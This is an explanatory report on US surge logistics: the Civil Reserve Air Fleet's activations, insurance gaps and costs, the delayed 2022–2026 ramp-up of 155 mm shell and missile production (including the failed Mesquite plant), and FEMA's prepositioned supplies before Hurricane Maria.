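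In the autumn President Bush sent reinforcements, and cargo piled up at American airfields. In late November or early December the Air Force asked airlines how they would react if it activated Stage II. The airlines asked it to wait because the freighters it wanted were about to carry Christmas parcels. Some officials Chenoweth interviewed believed that the airlines' lobbying had helped prevent a December activation. The Air Force replied that it had not needed the extra freighters until January. That account is not entirely convincing, since the backlogs had been growing since November. However, bad weather and crowded airfields caused some of the backlog, and more aircraft would not have reduced that part.

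The Stage II order went out without warning on 17 January 1991, ten minutes after the air war began. In January and February the Air Force had between 55 and 75 commercial freighters available. The two activations supplied 39 of them, and volunteers supplied the rest, roughly 30 to 50 percent.

By May 1991 commercial aircraft had flown more than 5,000 missions. They carried over 60 percent of the troops who travelled by air and about 25 percent of the cargo. The cargo share slightly overstates their contribution, because almost half of that weight travelled in passenger aircraft, and much of it was the troops' own baggage. Six airlines flew about half the missions, and Federal Express alone flew 560.

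The military's spending on commercial international flights rose from $536 million in fiscal 1990 to $1.93 billion in fiscal 1991. Most of the $1.4 billion increase was for the Gulf War. The increase doesn't include spending from the first weeks of the deployment, which fell in fiscal 1990.

Indirect evidence on punctuality suggests that aircraft usually arrived but that the military often could not use them well. Almost 85 percent of the cargo flights left from five airfields. At Dover in Delaware, the busiest, the number of cargo missions more than doubled in two weeks that winter. Aircraft queued for the same fuel trucks and ground crews. The military's tracking system lacked up-to-date information on commercial flights, so some airliners landed unannounced, and loaders had sometimes built pallets in the wrong shape for the aircraft. Passenger aircraft did not always fly the minimum of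 10 hours a day that the contract called for.

To relieve crowding at one base, the Air Force let Federal Express truck cargo to its own hub in New York and load it there. The airlines wanted to do this more often, but the Air Force preferred to keep control of cargo whose priority might change at the last minute. Civilian airports would also have objected to soldiers boarding with weapons.

Weapons also caused problems in the air. Some airlines were not certified to carry hazardous materials, so the military had to send expert couriers on their flights, and units did not always know in time that an aircraft would need one. Soldiers boarded with hand grenades, which flight attendants found in seat pockets, and several crews reportedly refused to fly. The airlines found replacements and the flights went ahead.

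### Who insures an airliner in a war

Most of the early confusion was about insurance. A new wide-body aircraft cost well over $100 million, and ordinary policies exclude or restrict coverage for war. When the government activated the fleet, some insurers cancelled their policies immediately and others gave about a week's notice.

Two government programmes were supposed to fill the insurance gap. The Department of Transportation covered losses from acts of war, such as a missile strike, and started its programme on 10 August. The Department of Defense covered other losses on military missions, such as a fuel truck exploding, and started its own on 17 August. The airlift command controlled neither programme, so activating the fleet did not automatically start the insurance.

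The two programmes also did not fit together. The war-risk insurance did not cover flights between two American airports, although many missions stopped in the United States to refuel or pick up more troops. It covered an aircraft from ramp to ramp, but not during refuelling or maintenance on the ground, even at Saudi airfields within range of Iraqi missiles. It also excluded commercial cargo on the way home, so airlines often flew back empty.

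At first the paperwork was slow as well. An airline reportedly had to collect up to three price quotes for each mission and each aircraft to prove that private insurance was unaffordable. If it swapped one aircraft for another, it had to start again. After complaints, the department began approving whole types of aircraft for weeks at a time, but making that change took weeks in a deployment that depended on speed.

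Many pilots' life insurance policies stopped paying once the government activated the fleet, so a pilot's family might have received only $75,000, the limit set by an international treaty on airline liability. Some companies struggled to find crews and paid the higher premiums themselves. Airlines also worried about how long the government would take to settle a claim. Commercial insurers typically paid within 48 hours, while the military's programme was underfunded and might have had to wait for Congress.

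The gaps never led to a disaster. One airline lost a million-dollar engine to a bird strike in Saudi Arabia, but its private insurer paid because the accident was unrelated to the war. Coalition forces controlled the skies. Chenoweth thought that harm to a commercial crew could have severely reduced membership in the fleet afterwards.

When Congress renewed the war-risk programme in October 1992, it extended coverage to the domestic legs of military missions. It still excluded commercial return flights, because covering them would have exposed taxpayers to risks on flights the government did not control. The Air Force wanted its own indemnity to start automatically when private insurance became unavailable, and to include carriers that volunteered. This would matter most in a small crisis, when volunteers do all the flying and there is no activation order to trigger the indemnity.

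### What the airlines learned, and what changed

Before 1990, an airline could pledge aircraft and reasonably assume they would never be called up. After the Gulf War, executives worried that customers they had turned away would stay with competitors. According to Arthur, the programme missed its membership goals for the next two years. By July 1993 airlines had pledged 476 aircraft, down from 506 before the war.

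The government responded with a new contract that guaranteed payment for eight hours a day for each activated aircraft, for up to 30 days, whether it flew or not. This put the cost of idle aircraft on the Air Force, which could keep them busy. The government also adjusted its rates to allow for unexpected costs.

Airlines suggested other ways to make membership worth the risk. One was a reverse reserve, in which Air Force transports would carry commercial cargo at Christmas. The Air Force objected that it would have to subsidise the flights and that they would wear out old aircraft. It was more interested in letting members land at military airfields, or in favouring them when the government negotiated foreign routes.

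It also wanted to pool other agencies' travel with its own and let only fleet members bid for any of it. The government has since adopted a version of this through its City Pair Program, in which airlines compete to carry federal employees on official trips at agreed fares. Passenger airlines must join the fleet to take part. For a large airline with little interest in troop charters, access to this program is probably the stronger reason to join.

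Some airline crew members also serve in the military reserves, which is an old weakness of the scheme because the military is likely to need them in the same war as their aircraft. Airlines therefore can't count reservists toward the four crews required for each aircraft. In 2002, after the attacks of September 2001 had led airlines to lay off pilots, GAO checked whether they could still supply enough crews. Airlines said they could, and one had ten for each aircraft.

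GAO concluded that the airlines could respond with the required aircraft and crews on time. It relied on statements from airline officials, supported by annual military inspections. The inspections make this better evidence than the statements alone, but a surprise call-up would have been a stronger test.

Airlines had pledged more capacity than the military needed. For a Stage III emergency, planners wanted cargo capacity equal to 120 Boeing 747s, and airlines had pledged 227. For passengers they wanted 136 and had 276. The military could not have used all the extra cargo capacity because its airfields could handle only a limited number of aircraft at once, so planners capped the fleet's contribution at 20.5 million ton-miles a day. Commercial freighters also take longer to unload than military ones, need special equipment because their decks are high off the ground, and cannot carry the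 largest military vehicles.

Preparing aircraft in advance had mixed results. In the 1980s the Air Force paid to fit passenger 747s, notably Pan Am's, with cargo doors and stronger floors so they could carry freight in a war. By the time auditors examined the programme in 1992, Pan Am had gone out of business, after flying 371 missions for the Gulf deployment. A government that pays to modify a company's equipment also takes on some of the risk that the company fails.

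The plan to use airliners as flying hospitals was not ready when the deployment began. Airlines had pledged 31 Boeing 767s to carry the wounded, but only for Stage III. To convert an aircraft, an airline had to remove the seats and install a kit with oxygen and other medical equipment. Only one prototype kit existed at the start of the deployment, and the manufacturer had built ten by the end of the war. The Air Force asked three airlines to volunteer their aircraft and was still negotiating when the fighting stopped. One obstacle was that the treaty limited an airline's liability only if passengers had the chance to buy extra insurance, and unconscious soldiers could not make that choice. Casualties were low, so the delay did no harm. The Air Force later moved these aircraft to Stage II.

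### Iraq, Kabul and Iran

The government next activated the fleet for the invasion of Iraq, calling only passenger aircraft. Arthur dates the activation from February to June 2003, which fits the start of the war in March. Official fact sheets have given the start as 2002, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because GAO reported on 30 December 2002 that the government had activated Stage I only once, in August 1990. This time the government decided to activate the fleet before the invasion, because it was choosing when the war would begin.

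The activation covered about five months of a much longer effort. From 2002 to 2006 the military spent an average of $2.1 billion a year on flights by member airlines, nearly four times the average of the previous five years. Almost all of this was ordinary paid business. Charter airlines could take the work without being ordered to, and the department could exempt extra flights from the 40 percent revenue limit if those flights helped avoid an activation.

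The Kabul evacuation was smaller and more sudden. The Taliban took the city on 15 August 2021, and a week later the Secretary of Defense activated 18 passenger aircraft from six airlines. The airliners stayed out of Kabul and carried evacuees onwards from bases elsewhere, which freed military aircraft for the dangerous flights out of the city. The whole operation moved more than 120,000 people, only some of them on the activated airliners.

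The government does not appear to have activated the fleet for the war with Iran. Reed's statement, made 12 days after the war began, described the fleet as ready and did not mention a call-up. That is weak evidence about the months that followed, but an activation would be hard to hide from the participating airlines' customers.

The war did produce a case of transport waiting for an order. According to Warren (2026), tens of thousands of Americans were trying to leave the Middle East. Warren, a Democratic senator who opposes the war, wrote to Reed in April to ask what his command had done. The command answered that it had moved more than 1,500 people connected with the State Department and had received no order to move other civilians, as Papp reported for CNBC in *Warren*. Closed airspace would have limited any airlift. Even so, a larger fleet would not have helped civilians the command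 had no order to move.

In the call-ups of 1991, 2003 and 2021, the military took only the type of aircraft it needed. In January 1991 it left 60 passenger aircraft with their airlines although it had technically activated them. A proposal to replace the stages with call-up by aircraft type would formalize this practice. It would also have spared the Air Force its negotiations over the 767s, which it could not call up without Stage III. The drawback is less predictability for airlines, which now know roughly how many aircraft they would lose at each stage. A call for every 767 would fall heavily on the airlines that own them, so the government would need a separate limit for each company.

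### What the fleet costs

The military divides its peacetime business into two parts. At the start of each fiscal year it guarantees a fixed buy, which covers the flights it knows it will need. The expansion buy covers any others. From 1997 to 2001 the fixed buy averaged about $300 million a year and the expansion buy about $280 million. After 2001 the total grew so much that the fixed buy made up only about a fifth of it. For 2007 the Air Force issued contracts worth more than $2.3 billion to 11 airlines and teams, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AMC Lines Up CRAF*.

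The programme has almost no budget line of its own because the military needed the flights anyway. Its cost is the difference between what the military pays for those flights and what it would pay the cheapest source for them with no reserve attached.

Nobody publishes that difference, but some of its parts are visible. Only members can bid, and the Air Force sets the rates from average costs, so it gives up some of the savings that open competition might bring. If this raised prices by 5 percent, the fleet would have cost about $28 million a year before 2002 and about $100 million a year during the wars. (The 5 percent is an assumption.)

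The choice of aircraft can raise the military's costs. In the first ten months of the 2002 fiscal year, Boeing 747s flew 892 of the 946 cargo missions that the military gave to large commercial aircraft. More than 40 percent of recent missions left some of the 747's space or weight allowance unused, and GAO thought smaller aircraft might have flown them more cheaply. The military's preference for 747s also weakened carriers' incentive to join the fleet, since members without 747s could not bid for this work.

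Military aircraft compete with the airlines for the same cargo. General Norton Schwartz, then head of Transportation Command, said that beyond about 200 C-17 transports, the cost of operating them would start to reduce the money for the airlines' contracts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Air Force crews have to fly to stay in practice, so some cargo could travel with them at little extra expense. When the military gives a load to an airline instead, it is partly paying for the reserve.

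Buying the aircraft would cost far more. At the $100 million per aircraft that Chenoweth gave as a minimum for a new wide-body, 253 aircraft would cost about $25 billion. Spread over 30 years, that is more than $800 million a year, not counting pilots. Second-hand aircraft would be cheaper, and new ones cost more now than in 1993, so the figure is only a rough guide. The government would also own a large fleet that it had little use for in peacetime.

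The guarantee could also cost the government money. In 2007 the department expected to bring about 70,000 military personnel home from overseas, which would cut the fixed buy by 40 percent, to about $180 million. It asked Congress for permission to guarantee up to 80 percent of its average spending on these flights in normal years, a limit Arthur put at nearly $450 million. In a year with no needs beyond the fixed buy, the government could have paid up to $270 million for flights it did not take. Arthur expected planners to be cautious and guarantee only about $300 million, which would have cut that exposure to $120 million.

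Bringing troops home makes the reserve more important, because the military would have to fly them farther in a crisis, but it also removes the routine flights that persuade airlines to join. Chenoweth noted the same contradiction in 1993.

The growth of commercial aviation has a less certain effect. By 2005 military business brought in less than 5 percent of U.S. airlines' cargo revenue and less than 2 percent of their passenger revenue. As the industry grows, military business becomes less attractive, but losing a few aircraft to a call-up also does less damage.

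The military has little influence over which aircraft are available to call up. Reed told the Senate that his command was watching manufacturing delays affecting its partner airlines. According to Aviation Week's *USAF*, the head of Air Force mobility has since warned that factories are building too few wide-body aircraft to meet demand, which could make the fleet harder to rely on. Military contracts are unlikely to change this. Chenoweth thought they could reinforce an airline's decision to buy a long-range aircraft but would never be the main reason for it.

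## Keeping factories able to restart: munitions

The Air Force can call up airliners because airlines buy and fly them anyway. Artillery shells have no civilian customers, so a government that may need many more has to store them in advance or keep factories that can make them quickly. The United States neglected its shell factories for decades and has been trying to rebuild them since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Officials announced targets and dates, so anyone can compare the promises with the results.

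### How a shell is made

The 155 mm shell, named for its diameter, is the standard round of Western howitzers. The main American version, the M795, starts as a block of steel. Furnaces heat the block to about 1,800 degrees Fahrenheit, and presses squeeze it into a hollow tube. Machines cut the tube to shape, and workers weld on a band near the base that grips the grooves in the gun barrel and makes the shell spin. The finished body is about 30 inches long and weighs about 75 pounds, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *155MM Metal Parts Market Survey*.

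The bodies then go to a second plant for a stage the Army calls load, assemble and pack. Workers there melt the explosive, usually TNT, pour it into the bodies and control how it cools, because a crack or bubble could set the shell off inside the gun.

Other factories make the fuze, which screws into the shell's nose and detonates it, and the propellant charge, which is loaded behind the shell and drives it out of the gun. In one set of contracts worth more than $961 million, the Army ordered 500,000 propellant charges of an older type and 2.2 million units of a newer modular one, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army awards key contracts to further enhance 155mm artillery production capacity*. A long-range shot uses five modules, so 2.2 million are enough for 440,000 shots.

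A complete round needs every part, so

monthly output = the smallest of (bodies, filling, propellant, fuzes)

In March 2026, shell bodies were the part of artillery production with the lowest output. The Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, called them "the limiting factor" (Army Times, 2026). The Army was also spending heavily on plants to fill the shells. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) describes a new complex in Iowa. A plant in Arkansas should eventually fill 50,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, and one in Kansas 12,000, according to its *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but most of that capacity will go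 unused until the forging plants can supply enough bodies.

The slowest step also changes over time. In May 2024 an Army official said explosives and propellants were still a difficulty, according to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. The next shortage may be howitzer barrels, which wear out with use. A 2024 budget document put Ukraine's demand for one type at more than 30 a month, more than the only American plant could make. In October 2026 the Army began looking for companies that could make up to 10 a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

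### Active, warm and cold lines

An active line is already making the product at a useful rate. To raise output, its owner adds shifts, orders more material and, past a certain point, buys more machines. The owner of a warm line still has to recruit most of the workforce, and its suppliers have to expand. A cold line's suppliers may have closed or stopped making what it needs.

| Line | Staff | Tooling | Suppliers | Quality approval |
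|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | add shifts | running, may need additions | larger orders | usually still valid |
| Warm | small crew trains newcomers | maintained, may be old | have to expand | repeat tests after changes |
| Cold | hire almost everyone | repair or replace | find again | start again |

Getting a new production line approved can take as long as building it. Before the Army accepts shells from a new line, the manufacturer has to pass a first article test by making sample shells and showing that they meet the specification. A line that has run continuously and unchanged can usually skip this test.

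The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, shows that a nearly closed production line may preserve little of what a factory needs to raise output. The United States sent well over a thousand Stingers to Ukraine in the first months of the war. The US military had not bought any for about 18 years, and orders from other countries had kept the line going at a low rate. In April 2022 Greg Hayes, then chief executive of the manufacturer, Raytheon, told investors that some components were no longer on sale and that the company would have to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker. The Army ordered 1,300 missiles in May 2022 and did not expect delivery until 2026. Raytheon brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones how to build the missile.

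TNT is a harder case because the United States had no line left to restart. The last American plant stopped making it in 1986, and the Army has since relied on imports, lately mostly from Poland. TNT is the main filling of the M795, the country's main shell. Each shell holds about 24 pounds, so making 100,000 a month would take roughly 13,000 metric tons of TNT a year. In November 2024 the Army awarded a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which it hoped would be ready around 2028, 42 years after the last one stopped production.

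### The 155 mm ramp since 2022

American factories were making about 14,000 155mm shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine. The Army initially aimed for about 80,000 a month by 2025. In 2023 Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, raised the target to 100,000, according to Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, later reported that a February 2024 plan set monthly targets of 75,000 for April 2025 and 100,000 for October.

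| Date | Shells a month | Date then promised for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 14,000 | none |
| Late 2023 | 28,000 | 2025 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | about December 2028, if replacement suppliers are ready |

DVIDS, the military's media service, reported that output of 155mm shells had doubled in a year to 28,000 a month as the Army expanded its existing plants. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, later found that the Army was still making 40,000 a month, the rate it had announced almost a year before. A month before that article, officials had still expected to miss the October target by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025).

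An Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. The Inspector General, who published an *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) the following July, put most of the blame on the plants that make the bodies. The plant-by-plant figures in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) support the Inspector General:

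| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Made per month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| All four | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Together the plants made 46,000 shell bodies a month, but the official output was 36,000. That equals the combined output of the two Pennsylvania plants, so the official number may leave out the Canadian bodies. By either count, the Army was less than halfway to its goal five months after the deadline.

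Scranton, whose buildings are more than a century old, was an active line with experienced workers, but it still fell 20,000 a month short because of trouble upgrading its equipment. An active line can speed up easily only as far as its existing machines allow. Expanding it further is an ordinary construction project.

The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing 155 mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026) in Stars and Stripes. Some of that money presumably bought shells rather than machines, so the total is not just the cost of expanding production by 22,000 shells a month.

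### The plant in Texas

The largest single failure was the factory in Mesquite, near Dallas, which General Dynamics owns and runs. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government to find out what went wrong. (General Dynamics said the reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances" but did not specify any errors when asked.)

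In the autumn of 2022 the company proposed a newer method instead of copying the Scranton process, which dates from the Korean War. In the newer method, a fast-spinning machine rolls the metal out like clay on a potter's wheel. Repkon, a Turkish manufacturer, had such a production line available at once, while conventional equipment would have arrived piece by piece. But Repkon had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made from a different steel, and former officials said it had never made the newer shell. The Army could not inspect lines in use elsewhere because Repkon cited its customers' privacy.

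The Army awarded the first contract without competition in November 2022 and ordered three production lines before anyone had shown that one worked. Within seven months the company was missing milestones. It missed a first article test in April 2024, and a month later the factory held its opening ceremony with shells shipped in from elsewhere. Robots caught fire, and presses misshaped nearly every shell. After eight missed deadlines, the Army halted work on two of the three lines in August 2025.

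The Inspector General put the cost at $469 million, and the Army later told ProPublica it was $533 million. The Army lifted the stop-work order in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). General Dynamics then agreed to put in $200 million and drop Repkon, as Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reported. The plan now is for two lines to make 20,000 bodies a month. The Army hopes to have other suppliers ready by December 2028 to make another 9,000. The Inspector General pointed out that the Army had not explained how a plant that had made nothing would reach the new rate.

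Repkon's American subsidiary also holds the contract for the new TNT plant in Kentucky. Making TNT differs from shaping steel, so the failure in Texas is not strong evidence about that project, but it is a reason to test early.

Army officials told the Inspector General that they knew the plan was "high-risk, high-reward" but chose it because adapting a finished line looked faster than ordering a new one. The Army also says it could not run formal tests until all the machinery was in place. That may be true, but it does not explain why the Army bought three lines at once. A copy of Scranton might also have missed the date, as Scranton itself did. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes officials at Scranton who had complained about the same contractor's slow responses and poor maintenance there.

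Competition might have helped, but the Army had few suppliers to choose from. In 2020 it gave work to a small Pennsylvania company to avoid relying on a single supplier, but General Dynamics bought the company. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only American maker of 155 mm shell bodies.

### What the 2026 missile contracts guarantee

The war with Iran used up missiles much faster than factories could replace them. Estimates of the loss differ: the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, thought the military might have fired up to 67 percent of its Patriot interceptors and 48 percent of its THAAD interceptors, while CNN's sources said roughly half and nearly 80 percent. (Both types shoot down ballistic missiles.) The Pentagon responded with contracts of up to seven years. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* lists the main ones:

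| Missile | Output per year before | Planned output per year | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 | $58.6 billion, seven years |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | $35.3 billion, seven years |
| Tomahawk | about 60 | more than 1,000 | $22.9 billion |
| SM-6 | about 125 | more than 500 | part of a group worth about $70 billion |

The Pentagon used to buy most munitions one year at a time, so a company that built a new factory for a large order could have the next year's order cut in half. A seven-year contract gives the company enough expected sales to pay for the factory. Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3 and THAAD missiles, says it will invest more than $8 billion by 2030. But under the usual American rules for multiyear contracts, Congress still has to fund each year's batch, and if it stops, the government pays the company a cancellation charge instead of buying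 the missiles.

These contracts pay for output, and none of the reported terms covers keeping a line ready after the orders end. If the Pentagon goes back to small yearly orders after the PAC-3 contract ends in fiscal 2032, it will own a full stock and Lockheed will have spare factory capacity with no customer for it, which is roughly how the Stinger line declined. The government could write the "switches" that McGrath and colleagues recommend into the contracts now, while it has some bargaining power.

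Even with funding in place, missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, so one ordered in July 2026 would arrive between August 2028 and October 2030. Solid rocket motors are the slowest step for now. Northrop Grumman has become a second supplier of motors for the PAC-3 interceptor, and Lockheed is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple production of the seekers that guide it.

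Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States had 18 munitions plants under construction, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eighteen Munitions Plants in the Works, Trump Tells UN*. The shell programme is a reason to count plants by what they deliver, because the Texas factory would have been on a list of plants under construction in 2023.

### What it costs to keep capacity idle

The cheapest way to keep a plant able to restart is to close it and maintain it, which the Army calls layaway. General Dynamics' contract for Scranton lets the company maintain the plant either by running it or through "layaway maintenance". The Army's ammunition budget has at times included separate lines for laying plants away and maintaining inactive ones. These sums are small compared with the cost of production, which makes them easy to cut, and the damage from a cut takes years to appear.

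Rent from idle buildings can cover part of a plant's upkeep. Since 1992 Congress has let the companies that run the Army's ammunition plants lease these buildings to private firms and spend the rent on upkeep. Tenants also keep the power, water and roads in use. But a tenant may be using a building when the Army needs it, so the lease needs to give the Army the right to take it back. The machines that once stood there may also be gone.

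A minimum-rate order costs the most. The government buys just enough each year to keep the line running and its workers employed, whether or not it needs the goods. The warm tank line in the Congressional Budget Office's study would have run on such an order. For 2026 the Navy asked for 57 Tomahawks, about one a week. An order that small keeps a line technically active, but it trains few workers and gives suppliers little reason to stay. RTX, Raytheon's parent company, now has to raise output about seventeenfold from that rate.

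The Pentagon's Warstopper programme also pays to protect the supply of goods that the military needs in war but hardly uses in peacetime. McGrath and colleagues say that the programme and the national stockpile of raw materials have arguably had too little money in recent years.

Much of the plant that the Army kept has aged badly, and many of its ammunition factories have been working since the Second World War. In November 2026 it signed a contract with 11 companies to build and modernise facilities at these plants, worth up to $4.17 billion over five years, according to UA.News' *The U.S. will invest more than $4 billion*. The Army may spend less, but the amount suggests how much repair it had put off. It was also unclear who managed the government-owned plants that contractors operate. GAO had recommended that the Army define this, and in July 2025 the Army was still updating the documents.

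### How large a stock a slow factory needs

When a war starts, the army needs shells at once but the factory speeds up slowly. A stock has to cover the difference. Suppose that the army needs *D* shells a month from the first day, that the factory starts at *P* a month, and that output rises in a straight line until it reaches *D* after *T* months. The gap is *D* − *P* at the start and zero at the end, so on average it is half of *D* − *P*. Over *T* months the stock has to supply

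(*D* − *P*) × *T* / 2

If American output rises steadily from 14,000 to 100,000 shells a month over 36 months, the cumulative shortfall against the higher rate is 86,000 × 18, or about 1.55 million shells. Each month cut from the ramp reduces the shortfall by 43,000.

If a complete round costs $3,000 and lasts 30 years, and the government pays 4 percent interest, holding one shell in reserve costs $220 a year. Replacement accounts for $100 of that and interest for $120. Storage is an additional cost, as it is for oil.

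| Ramp (months) | Stock needed | Cost to buy | Cost per year to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,548,000 | $4.6 billion | $341 million |
| 24 | 1,032,000 | $3.1 billion | $227 million |
| 18 | 774,000 | $2.3 billion | $170 million |
| 12 | 516,000 | $1.5 billion | $114 million |
| 6 | 258,000 | $0.8 billion | $57 million |

A warm line is therefore the cheaper choice when

its extra yearly cost < yearly cost of holding one shell × (*D* − *P*) × months saved / 2

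Halving the ramp from 36 months to 18 saves about $170 million a year. The $469 million Mesquite plant was meant to make 30,000 shell bodies a month, and the $36 million Kansas plant fills 12,000. At those prices, spare capacity for the missing 86,000 shells a month would cost about $1.6 billion to build. Spread over 30 years at the same interest rate, that is about $117 million a year, which leaves about $50 million of that saving for maintenance, a core crew and regular test batches. The warm line is slightly better value if the machines work and the makers of explosives and propellant can keep pace, but if it performed as Mesquite actually has, the stock would be better value.

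Making more shells in peacetime also raises *P*, but it is an expensive way to save on stock. One extra shell a month costs $36,000 a year and reduces the stock needed by 18 shells, which saves about $4,000 a year. The extra production is worth the money only if soldiers or allies use the shells, or if the busier line can also increase output faster.

The Congressional Budget Office's tank estimates allow a similar comparison. To supply 120 tanks a month from the first day of a war, a country needs a stock of 4,320 tanks if its production line is closed and about 2,600 if the line is warm. At roughly $6 million each, holding the extra 1,700 or so would cost nearly $800 million a year on the same assumptions. Keeping the line warm cost about $700 million a year more than closing it, so the two options cost about the same, but the warm line would also have built that many tanks in about 15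 years.

Real ramps are rarely straight. If nothing arrives until the notice time *N* has passed, and output then climbs steadily to the full rate at month *T*, the stock has to supply

(*D* − *P*) × (*N* + *T*) / 2

With a notice time of 12 months, the 36-month ramp needs about 2.06 million shells instead of 1.55 million. The same calculation applies to anything that takes years to build, including data centres.

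The actual shell ramp was far worse than either version. Interpolating between the published monthly rates gives about 1.5 million shells made between the invasion of Ukraine and March 2026. At 100,000 a month, the United States would have needed 4.9 million, so the gap was about 3.4 million, more than twice the formula's answer, and was still growing by about 64,000 a month. Over roughly the same period, more than 3.6 million shells left American stocks, over three million of them for Ukraine. New production could have replaced well under half of them, and old stock covered most of the rest. An army without such a stock has to fire less, as in 1952, when the US Army ordered its units in Korea to ration ammunition while production caught up.

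The result is also only as accurate as the estimate of *D*. *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces were at one point firing about 8,000 M795 shells a day, or around 240,000 a month. At that pace, a year of American output at the 2022 rate would have lasted three weeks. A factory that reached its full target of 100,000 a month would still fall 140,000 short every month, and no finite stock could cover that indefinitely. The Pentagon has not settled what it would need. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GAO found the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements.

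## Placing supplies before a disaster

A town that has lost its water can wait only a few days for supplies, whereas an army with a stock of old shells can wait months for new ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US government's response to disasters, therefore keeps water, meals, tarpaulins and generators in warehouses and moves them towards a hurricane before it makes landfall. This has mostly worked on the mainland. In September 2017, however, two hurricanes struck the US islands in the Caribbean within two weeks, and the shipments that reached their destinations in Puerto Rico took an average of 69 days.

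### From the warehouse to the street

FEMA's two largest distribution centres are in Fort Worth, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. Before a storm, trucks carry goods to federal staging areas near the expected damage. The goods then go to state-run sites, where residents collect them. According to *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, FEMA's responsibility ends when the state takes ownership of the goods, and the state has to manage the rest of the distribution.

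In early 2026 the distribution centres held millions of meals, millions of litres of water and more than 650,000 blankets, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *States Reeling from Winter Storm Encounter a Smaller FEMA*. For Hurricane Sally in 2020, FEMA listed more than 4 million litres of water, 3.2 million meals, 117,000 tarpaulins and 23 generators. That is enough water to give about 1.3 million people three litres each for one day.

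These goods are cheap compared with shells, but they spoil faster. The auditors priced a meal at $5.16, a litre of water at 55 cents and a tarpaulin at $40, so a million meals and a million litres of water cost about $5.7 million. Ready-to-eat meals keep for about three years in a cool warehouse and less in the heat. If FEMA replaces a third of the food and water every year and the government pays 4 percent interest, holding this stock costs about $2.1 million a year, plus rent and staff.

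The stock also has to suit the people who will use it. GAO's *Disaster Response* (2026) reports that FEMA has held feeding and care supplies for infants and toddlers. Officials and service providers told GAO that one lesson was to prioritise infant formula that parents can use without electricity or safe water.

### Two hurricanes in two weeks

FEMA kept one warehouse in Puerto Rico to serve both that island and the US Virgin Islands. On 6 September 2017 Hurricane Irma passed just north of both territories and wrecked much of St Thomas and St John, two of the Virgin Islands. FEMA sent most of the warehouse's stock to help. PropertyCasualty360's *FEMA emptied its Puerto Rico warehouse just before Hurricane Maria struck* (2018) gives the figures:

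| Item | Before Irma | Gone by 15 September | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (litres) | 718,370 | 90% | about 72,000 |
| Meals | about 250,000 | 61% | about 98,000 |
| Cots | 4,422 | 100% | 0 |
| Tarpaulins | 13,272 | 100% | 0 |

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September and closed its ports before FEMA had refilled the warehouse. Only 180 units of plastic roof sheeting remained, about 1 percent of the inventory, according to Route Fifty's *FEMA Acknowledges Shortcomings In Puerto Rico Hurricane Response* (2018).

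Sending the goods to St Thomas is easy to defend, because people there needed them at once and Maria did not become a tropical storm until 16 September. Replacing them was harder. According to FEMA's review of its own performance that season (FEMA 2018), a barge from the mainland takes six or seven days, plus loading and unloading. There were about four days' warning of Maria, so delivery alone took longer than the warning. A refill had to leave by about 12 September, before anyone had reason to expect Maria. FEMA could have met that date only by reordering automatically as the stock went out, and even then Hurricane Jose was interfering with shipping to the Caribbean.

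The empty warehouse probably did less harm than the headlines suggested, because it had never held much. Its full stock of water came to less than a fifth of a litre for each of Puerto Rico's 3.7 million residents. On 23 September, three days after the storm, a barge brought 6,000 cots and 924,000 litres of water, which was more water than the warehouse had held before Irma. A full warehouse would have helped some people during those three days, but it could not have supplied the island.

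FEMA's *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025) disputes press reports that the agency ran out of supplies for Puerto Rico. FEMA points out that it had placed more goods offshore while Maria made landfall, and says supplies "did not run out". This is compatible with the warehouse figures, since FEMA still had goods elsewhere.

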